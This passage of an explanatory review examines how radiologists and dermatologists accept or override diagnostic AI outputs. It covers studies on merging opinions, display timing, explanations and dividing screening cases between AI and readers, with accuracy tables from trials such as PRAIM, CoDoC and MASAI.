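| Second year, after learning which flags to trust | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Second year, after deferring more to every flag | 7 | 5 | 17 |

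The growing deference in the last row still slightly reduces errors, because most flags are right. But ten patients would be wrongly diagnosed with a clot, up from two in the first year, and would probably be given blood thinners, which can cause bleeding.

To find out which happened, experts could re-read a sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would still be rejecting most false alarms in the second year. Hospitals could also hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans for a short time, to check whether radiologists were still as good at finding clots without it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout, and the nearly random way scans reach radiologists, to estimate how the AI affected their skill.

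The existing figures offer only weak clues. If radiologists had come to defer to the AI in general, they should also have diagnosed fewer clots on scans it read as negative, but that rate barely changed. The steady rate is what one would expect if they had learned that the flags were reliable. It would also fit a third possibility the researchers raise, that radiologists accept flags to avoid blame for a missed clot. That fear would give them no reason to accept a negative read.

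Radiologists who read the most scans (a median of 982 each) and those who read the fewest (a median of seven) both accepted 84% of the AI's flags. This counts against the idea that radiologists learned from personal experience to accept more flags, because frequent readers had many more chances to see how the flags turned out and so should have ended up accepting more. However, the averages include their early, more sceptical months, which would hide some of the difference.

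Some of the fall may be unrelated to the radiologists' attitudes, because the developer improved the display during these years, new sites joined, and the first year included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients after the AI came into use, but this is hard to interpret because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%.

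Individual radiologists varied widely around these averages. Some still rejected half of the flags after five years, although many radiologists read so few scans that one or two rejections could put them in this group. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts to inspect them accepted 91% of flags, while those who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45% both accepted 81%. The researchers suggest that those who inspected the fewest alerts were ignoring the AI and those who inspected the most were checking it closely, which would mean that opposite habits can produce the same override rate.

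### When patients came back for another scan

Follow-up scans offer some evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages imply that radiologists had first diagnosed a clot in about 48 of them despite a negative AI read, and had rejected an AI flag in about 26.

| First scan | Second scan: neither saw a clot | Both saw a clot | Only the radiologist saw a clot |
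|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist saw a clot (about 48) | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| Only the AI saw a clot (about 26) | 65% | 31% | 4% |

Treatment can clear a clot within a month, so a second scan without a clot is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was mistaken. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot on the first scan, both saw one again in only 36% of cases. The 54% therefore does not establish that radiologists were wrong in more than half of their overrides.

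The rejected flags are more worrying, because those patients presumably went without treatment for a clot. In about nine of the 26, the radiologist diagnosed a clot on the second scan. Some of these clots may have been new. Doctors also usually repeat a scan because a patient is still unwell, so the proportion with a missed clot is probably much lower among all patients with rejected flags. Nine patients are too few to show how often radiologists were wrong to reject a flag.

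### How one reader can make both errors

A radiologist who gives an AI's output the same weight in every case can rely on it too little in most cases and too much in others. Suppose an AI marks 90% of breast cancers of most kinds, but only 40% of those that look like a faint asymmetry between the breasts. It also wrongly marks 10% of harmless findings of either kind. A radiologist spots a finding, estimates a 10% chance that it is cancer, and then looks at the AI's output.

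The table compares three ways of using the AI. The middle column assumes the radiologist gives the AI about a quarter of the weight its usual accuracy deserves, as radiologists did with CheXpert, and the last column assumes full weight. Neither column accounts for the AI's weakness on faint asymmetries.

| What the AI did | Correct chance of cancer | Estimate with a quarter of the weight | Estimate with full weight |
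|---|---|---|---|
| Marked an ordinary finding | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| Left an ordinary finding unmarked | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Left a faint asymmetry unmarked | 7% | 6% | 1% |

A radiologist who gives the AI a quarter of the weight reacts far too little to it on ordinary findings and slightly too much when it doesn't flag the faint asymmetry. The lack of a flag should have little effect there, because the AI often misses such cancers. An uncertain output can mislead in a similar way, as when CheXpert's intermediate probabilities raised radiologists' estimates that should have fallen.

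The overreaction in this example is too small to explain the drop in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured. Their readers probably gave much more weight to the absence of a mark than in this example, or stopped looking before they noticed any finding to weigh against it. When the AI marks a spot, readers have a particular place to inspect and may then dismiss the mark, whether or not it is right. They are less likely to question the absence of a mark because it gives them no particular place to inspect.

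Telling this radiologist to trust the AI fully would correct both estimates for ordinary findings. But it would also lower the estimate for the faint asymmetry from 6% to 1%, and a woman with a 7% chance of cancer would probably go home without further tests.

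## 2019 to 2026: combining separate opinions, changing the display and training readers

Clinicians would use AI better if they could tell which of its reads to accept. Researchers have tried leaving that choice to a formula, changing when and how clinicians see the AI's output, and giving clinicians practice with it. In all three approaches, a clinician still gives an opinion on every case.

### Merging two separate opinions

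The clinician and the AI can judge a case separately, and a formula then combines their answers. Because the clinician never sees the AI's output, they cannot be misled by it or reject it.

The simplest formula averages the two probabilities. A more flexible one adds their log-odds, each multiplied by a weight:

**merged log-odds = *u* × clinician's log-odds + *v* × AI's log-odds + a constant**

Researchers choose the weights that best fit past cases with known diagnoses, and the constant adjusts for how common the disease is. The more accurate source usually gets the larger weight. The weights also account for overlap between the clinician's and the AI's opinions. If both always gave the same well-calibrated probability, the best weights would add up to 1, because the second opinion would provide no new information.

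Suppose a dermatologist puts the chance that a mole is melanoma at 10%, and an AI puts it at 80%. The mole is a melanoma. Half the lesions in the set are melanomas, so the constant is zero, and the fitted weights are 0.3 for the dermatologist and 0.9 for the AI.

| Method | Calculation | Merged chance of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (10% + 80%) / 2 | 45% |
| Weighted log-odds | 0.3 × (−2.20) + 0.9 × 1.39 = 0.59 | 64% |

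With a cut-off of 50%, the weighted formula reverses the dermatologist's mistaken rejection, but the average does not. The formula will also reverse some correct rejections, because if its probabilities are accurate, 36 of every 100 lesions with a merged score of 64% are harmless.

Radiologists working with CheXpert underweighted the AI and ignored the overlap. A fitted formula avoids both mistakes, and in that experiment it had a higher AUC than the AI alone. It should also rarely do much worse than the AI on cases like those used to fit it, because it can give the clinician's opinion a weight near zero if it adds nothing.

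### Merged opinions on skin lesions and mammograms

Hekler, Utikal and colleagues (2019), in *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence*, combined dermatologists' diagnoses with an AI's. The dermatologists alone were right 42.9% of the time, the AI alone 81.6%, and the two combined 83.0%. The gain over the AI is small, but notable given how much less accurate the dermatologists were.

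When the task was only to separate cancers from harmless lesions, the merged classifier had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 84%, compared with 86.1% and 89.2% for the AI. When the researchers lowered the AI's threshold for calling a lesion cancer until it also caught 89% of cancers, its specificity fell to 81.5%, which was 2.5 points below the merged classifier's.

A much larger test came from the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a competition in which 126 teams submitted algorithms for reading screening mammograms. In *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) combined the eight best algorithms into one AI. They then fitted a formula that merged the eight scores with the radiologist's decision, entered as 1 for a recall and 0 otherwise. The final tests covered 25,657 American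 women and 68,008 Swedish women. The table compares specificity when the AI and the merged score are set to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

| Readers | Sensitivity | AI alone | Radiologists alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American radiologist | 85.9% | 76.1% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| First Swedish reader | 77.1% | 92.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Two Swedish readers with consensus | 83.9% | 81.2% (best single algorithm) | 98.5% | 98.1% |

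Combining a single radiologist's opinion with the AI's gave better results than either alone. It removed about one in six of the American radiologists' false alarms and more than half of those from Swedish first readers, without missing more cancers overall. An AI that is clearly worse than a radiologist can therefore still improve the radiologist's results.

Combining the AI's opinion with the radiologists' did not improve on the consensus of two Swedish readers. Schaffter and colleagues suggest that the formula, which they had fitted to single American radiologists, gave too little weight to the more reliable consensus. A hospital that used such a formula would need to refit it when its readers or its AI changed.

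The comparison with AI alone probably favours the radiologists, and therefore the merged score. A cancer counted only if a biopsy confirmed it within a year of the mammogram, which was more likely if the radiologists had recalled the patient than if only the algorithms had flagged the cancer. The algorithms also date from 2017, and the Google system later tested in Britain did about as well as a first reader. Schaffter and colleagues merged the opinions after the radiologists had given them, so no radiologist had to accept a formula's decision about a patient.

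### A second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule under which a human always approves the final decision, whereas a formula for combining opinions can overrule the only doctor who has looked at the image. A doctor and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second doctor breaks the tie.

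Under this rule, the final answer differs from the AI's only when both doctors reject it. If each doctor is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and all their errors are independent, the formula that Berger and colleagues derive can be rearranged to match the arithmetic of overrides:

**final accuracy = *m* − *m*(1 − *h*)² + (1 − *m*)*h*²**

The second term is the share of cases in which both doctors wrongly reject a correct read, and the third is the share in which both rightly reject a wrong one. The rule beats the AI alone only if two doctors who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. If each doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI's accuracy must be below about 84% for the rule to beat it.

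Errors are rarely independent, which can erase the gain from combining opinions. The next table assumes that doctors are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

| How errors are related | Mistaken overrides | Sound overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 7.2% | 9.8% | 82.6% |
| Doctors are right only half the time when the AI is wrong | 5.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| Doctors share two-thirds of their errors with each other | 16.0% | 12.0% | 76.0% |

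In the second row, the doctors tend to misread the same images as the AI, so they seldom correct its errors. In the third, the second doctor tends to repeat the first one's mistakes, so the tie-break often confirms a mistaken override. Merging opinions by formula has the same weakness, because the formula can correct few of the AI's errors when the other opinion is wrong on the same cases.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing data, including two sets of 100 skin lesions, each with 20 melanomas. One set consisted of dermatoscope images read by 157 dermatologists, and the other of ordinary photographs read by 145. They formed every possible pair of dermatologists and used their own AI. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three dermatologists on the dermatoscope images and 8.5 points more accurate on the photographs.

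It was still less accurate than the AI alone, both on the skin lesions and on four other datasets covering deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and political forecasts. Changing the AI's operating point did not eliminate the gap. In both skin datasets, the dermatologists agreed with one another more than with the AI, even after correcting for chance agreement (third row of the table). The rule also gives each participant one vote regardless of accuracy, so it cannot give more weight to a much better AI, as a fitted formula can.

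Its main advantage is that it saves labour. With the accuracies in the table and independent errors, the first doctor would disagree with the AI in 38% of cases, so the rule would need an average of 1.38 doctors per case. A majority vote that calls a third doctor only to break ties would need 2.42. The actual saving ranged from 28% to 44% across the six datasets.

These second doctors had judged the images without knowing what anyone else thought. The British arbitrators who dismissed the Google system's flags knew that the AI and a colleague disagreed, and could see what each had marked. A second doctor who has that information might side with the colleague more often than the simulated ones did, which would mean more overrides.

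### Reading before or after seeing the AI

Most hospitals show the AI's output to the clinician, and when they show it may matter. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

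| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional read | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Share of real findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| False alarms among absent findings | 8% | 9% | 6% |

The radiologists were less accurate than the AI in both orders. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so reporting nothing would have been 93% accurate. The radiologists missed no more findings than the AI, and their lower accuracy came from extra false alarms, some of which may have been deliberate caution.

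The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI. But the German dermatologists who compared melanomas with moles switched to the AI's answer in over 40% of disagreements, so recording an answer first does not always make people this reluctant to change it. The radiologists may have felt that returning to a list of 33 findings was too much work.

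Showing the AI's output at once made the radiologists follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who saw the output at once were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these small differences are real, showing the output at once gives higher overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

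The display also affected the answers. The software showed the AI's confidence in every finding and added a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw this from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored from 60% to 65%, but only 20% of those from 55% to 59%. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output reported 40% and 25%. They had made nearly all of these decisions before any triangle appeared, so their gap mostly reflects differences between the findings. The larger gap in the other group suggests that the triangle influenced radiologists far more than a few points of confidence should. Fogliato and colleagues found this effect mainly on findings not critical to the animal's health.

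### How the AI's operating point pulls readers

An AI's result can also change how readily radiologists call anything abnormal. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand had three Swedish radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists double-read the mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with Lunit's AI. The AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The table compares their results before consensus discussion with those of the radiologists who originally screened the women.

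| | Original screening | Study radiologists without AI | Study radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 34% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 84% | 78% | 69% |
| Specificity | 96% | 67% | 85% | 96% |
| PPV | 93% | 72% | 84% | 95% |

The study radiologists flagged far more women than the original readers had. They had not been told how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became quicker to flag. After seeing the AI's output, they moved back towards its stricter operating point. Across the two reader positions, they dropped 168 flags and added only six. Of the dropped flags, 111 were false alarms and 57 were cancers. The radiologists had rated nearly all of these cases only three out of five for suspicion, so they mostly deferred to the AI where they were already unsure.

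The radiologists' accuracy rose from 75% to 81%, nearly matching the AI's 82%. They found 34 more cancers than the AI alone and raised only 42 more false alarms, which would be an excellent trade-off in a group where half of the women have cancer. In ordinary screening, with about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 150 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, far above the Dutch range of 14 to 33. Radiologists would presumably flag fewer women in ordinary screening, as the original readers did.

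Whether this display helped therefore depends on the group of women. If a clinic uses AI to select high-risk women for closer reading, an operating point designed for everyone could lead radiologists to drop flags they should keep. Only three radiologists took part. They always read with AI second, so practice may also have contributed to the change.

### Explanations that raised trust more than accuracy

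Dermatologists might make better use of an AI that gave the kind of reasons they use themselves. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built one that named the features it had detected, such as an irregular network of thick lines, and outlined them on the image. They had 116 clinicians judge melanomas and moles without the AI, then with only its diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well.

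| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, and the extra 0.9 points with explanations could easily be due to chance. But explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often. The increase in agreement with its errors was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch those errors. The boxes on chest X-rays in the 2022 experiment had a similar effect.

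The AI alone scored 81% on its full test set, so assisted reading was still about eight points behind. In the last phase, the clinicians could see whether the AI's diagnosis was certain or uncertain, but this did not help them decide when to trust it. They rated their trust in it almost identically in both cases.

The same group had more success with a simpler display. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave only its highest-confidence explanation, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust or confidence. The average of sensitivity and specificity for 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added. The AI alone scored 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, so the explanations closed perhaps two-fifths of the remaining gap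 between the dermatologists and the AI.

That gain amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist, because each judged only 16. They also saw the same images in the same order in both sessions, and the explanations always came in the second. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice, although the sessions were at least two weeks apart.

Eye tracking in the 2025 study suggests that the dermatologists did not override the AI carelessly. Without explanations, they looked at an average of 19.6 points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7. Harder images may have caused both the longer looks and the disagreements. Still, a display that only made dermatologists look for longer would probably not prevent many mistaken overrides.

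### Practice and feedback

Teaching readers when an AI tends to be wrong would address the problem more directly, since they could then reject its output selectively. In two of the experiments already described, physicians diagnosing tuberculosis learned the right answer after each practice case, and doctors diagnosing skin diseases from photographs learned it after each image. Assisted readers still performed worse than the AI alone in both experiments.

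Everyone in those experiments received feedback, so the results do not show that it fails. It may have helped a good deal without closing the gap. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give only some readers the outcomes of their practice cases, then test all of them on new images alongside the AI. The practice cases would also need to include enough of the AI's characteristic errors, such as false marks on faint calcifications, for readers to learn to recognise them. The 2025 skin study recommends showing trainees where experts look, but did not test whether this makes them better at judging an AI's advice.

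Everyday screening is a poor substitute for such training because radiologists soon find out whether an AI flag they accepted was correct, but find out late or never that one they rejected was correct.

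## 2022 to 2026: dividing cases between AI and radiologist

Delegation assigns each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. Radiologists cannot override the AI on cases it decides alone, or be misled by it on cases they read without its output. Delegation is attractive because the radiologists who used CheXpert misjudged how much its predictions added to their own reading.

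Most studies of delegation in real screening programmes compare it only with ordinary double reading. They have no AI-alone arm, so they cannot show whether delegation recovers the accuracy lost to overrides.

### How a score decides who reads

The usual rule for dividing cases has two thresholds. The AI scores every case, reports those below the lower threshold as normal and flags those above the upper one. A radiologist reads everything in between. Developers should choose the thresholds using cases the AI was not trained on, then test the rule on a third set. Otherwise the thresholds may suit only the cases used to choose them.

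Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 800 have cancer. The AI alone would recall every woman who scores above its operating point and clear the rest. The table shows what would change if radiologists decided instead.

| AI score | Women | Cancers | Effect of letting radiologists decide | False alarms per cancer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 65,000 | 15 | 5 more cancers found, 1,500 more false alarms | 300 | AI |
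| Just below the operating point | 28,000 | 165 | 80 more cancers found, 800 more false alarms | 10 | Radiologist |
| Just above the operating point | 6,000 | 220 | 50 more cancers missed, 5,000 fewer false alarms | 100 | Radiologist |
| Highest | 1,000 | 400 | 50 more cancers missed, 250 fewer false alarms | 5 | AI |

The last column uses the Dutch range of 14 to 33 false alarms per cancer. With this division, radiologists would read only 34,000 mammograms, and the programme would find 650 cancers and raise 2,180 false alarms. Radiologists deciding every case would find 605 cancers with 3,430 false alarms, and the AI alone would find 620 with 6,380.

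The gain comes entirely from differences between the score bands. If the AI made better decisions than the radiologist at every score, the best rule would give it every case.

Some designs use only a lower threshold, which saves reading time but cannot find additional cancers. In an early test, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), an AI scored 2,652 mammograms from 1 to 10. Reporting every mammogram with a score of 5 or less as normal would have cut reading by 47% but missed 7% of the cancers. Lowering the threshold to 2 would have missed 1% of the cancers but cut reading by 17%.

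### Tests that included the AI alone

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested decision referral, a rule with two thresholds, on German mammograms. The AI came from the company Vara, which funded the study. They chose the thresholds using one group of women's mammograms and tested the rule on other women's, including 82,851 mammograms from two screening sites that had played no part in the AI's development. The table gives the results for those two sites.

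| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI performed worse than the average radiologist, but dividing the cases between them gave better results than either alone. The AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms without a radiologist. It separated cancers from healthy cases more accurately when it was confident, with an AUC of 0.98 on those cases and 0.95 on the full set.

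A programme could also choose thresholds that favour sensitivity or save more work. One setting raised sensitivity to 93.3% but lowered specificity to 91.0%, with the AI clearing 44.5% of mammograms. Another raised specificity to 95.9% and kept sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's, with the AI clearing 73.8%.

The results come from a simulation in which nobody could reject a confident AI read. They also count only cancers that the original screening had found, so the study cannot measure how many interval cancers the AI would have marked as normal, or how many cancers it would have caught that both original readers missed.

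Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed a more general method called CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works with an existing AI without retraining it. All it needs is a set of past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates what would happen if a clinician decided those cases instead of the AI:

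**advantage of the clinician = λ × change in sensitivity + (1 − λ) × change in specificity**

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. If the advantage is positive, the case goes to the clinician. When there are few past cancers, the estimates vary erratically from one score to the next, so CoDoC smooths them. Smoothing gave better results than a plain search for thresholds when there were few past cases, but made almost no difference when there were many.

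The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table shows the versions of CoDoC meant to reduce false alarms.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC: AI or first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
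| CoDoC: AI or two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The first reader was slightly less accurate than the AI overall. But using that reader's decision for about 15% of women removed over 40% of the AI's false alarms, with almost no loss of sensitivity. This is good evidence that a less accurate reader can improve on an AI if the reader decides only well-chosen cases. In many experiments, assisted readers who could override the AI on any case failed to improve on it.

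CoDoC also did better than two readers with arbitration while using a third as many human reads. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the specificities in the table correspond to a reduction of about a fifth.

The team applied CoDoC to chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using five commercial AI systems. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. For three of them, sending between a quarter and a third of the X-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. For the two most accurate systems, delegating cases with CoDoC brought no overall improvement.

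To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC train on the test cases and use up to ten ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on the AI. Radiologists may still have been right about some X-rays that these systems misread, but the AI's score did not identify which ones. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying radiologists to read the uncertain ones.

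A rule that uses more than the score might find those cases. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of uncertainty to an algorithm that learns when to refer a case to an expert. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the modified algorithm referred 36% of patients instead of 69% and scored the same on a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV.

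### A policy for the CheXpert radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues ran a chest X-ray experiment that included radiologists who could see the AI's output, which neither Leibig's study nor CoDoC did. They could therefore compare the AI alone, unaided radiologists and assisted radiologists at every AI score, and they calculated which of the three should decide each case. Their policy minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and radiologists' time.

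They did not know the dollar cost of a missed finding, so they tried a wide range of values. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's read costs about $10 and rarely prevents enough errors to be worth it. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists take part in more cases, up to 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the AI's output.

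Unaided radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient. The policy with the fewest costly errors lets the AI decide nearly half of the cases alone, which saves about $4.90 of reading time per case. It also makes better decisions than unaided or AI-assisted radiologists.

Assisted reading was rarely the best choice because the AI's confident negative reads were better accepted without a radiologist's review, and its uncertain reads misled radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own, it would be best to show them its output in many more cases. Training them to combine the evidence correctly would therefore change the best policy.

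The calculation assumes that the AI is free and that every human read costs $10, although using estimated reading times instead made little difference. It treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio implied by the radiologists' own choices. It relies on the expert panel's answers. Few X-rays had an AI prediction above 80%, so the calculation provides little evidence about who should decide those cases.

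A more practical problem is that the policy covers one finding at a time, and the main results are for airspace opacity. If the AI ruled out an opacity but a radiologist still had to check the X-ray for a collapsed lung or a fracture, the hospital would save much less than $4.90. The policy therefore suits cases where the referring doctor has one specific question. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases the AI could not classify confidently.

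### The argument for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Radiology* in 2025 that AI and radiologists should usually do separate jobs. They proposed three arrangements. The AI could prepare the case, for example by collecting relevant history from the patient's records, before a radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist could interpret the images first, and the AI could then draft the report. A hospital could also divide the cases, with the AI handling some alone.

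Only dividing the cases would recover accuracy lost to mistaken overrides. In the other two arrangements, the AI gives no diagnosis for the radiologist to reject. Those arrangements could save time and prevent the AI from misleading anyone, but they would lose whatever the AI could have added to the diagnosis.

One objection is that patients and doctors may refuse to let an AI decide alone. The American breast radiologist Wendie Berg told Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, that they are "not yet ready to accept AI interpretation without oversight by a radiologist". In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues designed their study around the preferences of women and screen readers, and used AI to support human decisions rather than replace them. Such reluctance is a reason to move slowly, but it does not show that oversight makes decisions more accurate.

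A stronger objection is that thresholds can go out of date without anyone noticing. Kelly and colleagues had to change theirs when they moved from old mammograms to new ones. Software updates can have a similar effect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a new version of one AI gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That was an improvement, but a rule tuned to the old version would send different women to radiologists. If radiologists no longer read the cases that the AI clears, a programme needs another way to detect such changes, such as having radiologists read a random sample of them.

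### An alert after the radiologist has decided

Germany's PRAIM study put a cautious version of decision referral into practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara's software labelled 56.7% of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, but radiologists still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, radiologists first read each mammogram without help. If they judged it unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

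At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 women. The alerts had the following results.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough to trigger an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and the resulting recalls produced fewer than two false alarms for each cancer. The study describes these 204 cancers as cases radiologists would otherwise have missed. That may overstate the benefit, because every woman had two readers and the other reader may have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and without longer follow-up, nobody knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

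An alert shown after the radiologist's first judgement avoids some of the harm that advice can do when it is visible from the start. The radiologist has already searched the image, so the AI's marks cannot draw attention away from the rest of it. The alert prompts a second look only at mammograms the radiologist was about to clear, so it cannot lead them to drop a suspicion, as a missing mark or low score can.

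Timing alone does not make people accept correct advice. In the experiment with X-rays of dogs, veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer first kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. The German alerts were probably more persuasive because they were rare and were right more often than CAD marks. Radiologists saw an alert for fewer than 1 in 100 women, and at least 1 in 11 alerts concerned a woman with cancer, whereas only about 1 in 220 CAD marks was on a cancer.

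The protection could weaken over time if radiologists search less carefully because they expect an alert to catch anything serious. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data come from an early period, when radiologists were still learning to use the software.

### Overriding a "normal" label

The "normal" labels worked differently, because radiologists could see them before opening the mammogram. They still sent 8,032 of the women with this label to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905. Of those recalled, 20 had cancer, so these overrides produced 94 false alarms for each cancer found, about three times the upper end of the Dutch range.

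Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared all of these mammograms without a human read. The table gives the difference from ordinary double reading, adjusted for which radiologists used the software and which mammograms they used it for.

| | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| AI support as used | +17.6% | −2.5% |
| AI support, with "normal" cases cleared automatically | +16.7% | −15.0% |

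Clearing the "normal" cases automatically would have missed very few cancers, avoided many false alarms and cut reading by more than half. This is the closest PRAIM comes to measuring the harm from overrides, since it compares following the AI with overriding it for the same women. But the comparison covers only the AI's most confident negative reads, and the study did not follow these women long enough to count interval cancers.

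PRAIM mainly compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading, not with the AI alone. After adjustment, AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for double reading, and led to slightly fewer recalls. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form that in some cases might never have caused harm.

The need for adjustment is a weakness. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for those labelled "normal" and switched to their usual software for the rest. Without adjustment, the group read without AI would have contained more than its share of the cancers. The result held in several alternative analyses, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

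### Triage in Sweden and Spain

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after follow-up for interval cancers. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, according to ecancer, but it never cleared or recalled a woman on its own.

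| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026), and the detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that AI support reduced reading by 44%. The trial met its main goal of showing that AI support did not meaningfully increase interval cancers. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

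AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but prevented at most about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 in the same period. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared later, perhaps at the next screen, or would never have caused symptoms. The higher sensitivity is not evidence for either possibility, because finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The next screening round should help to separate them, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to detect if the extra ones were mostly early finds.

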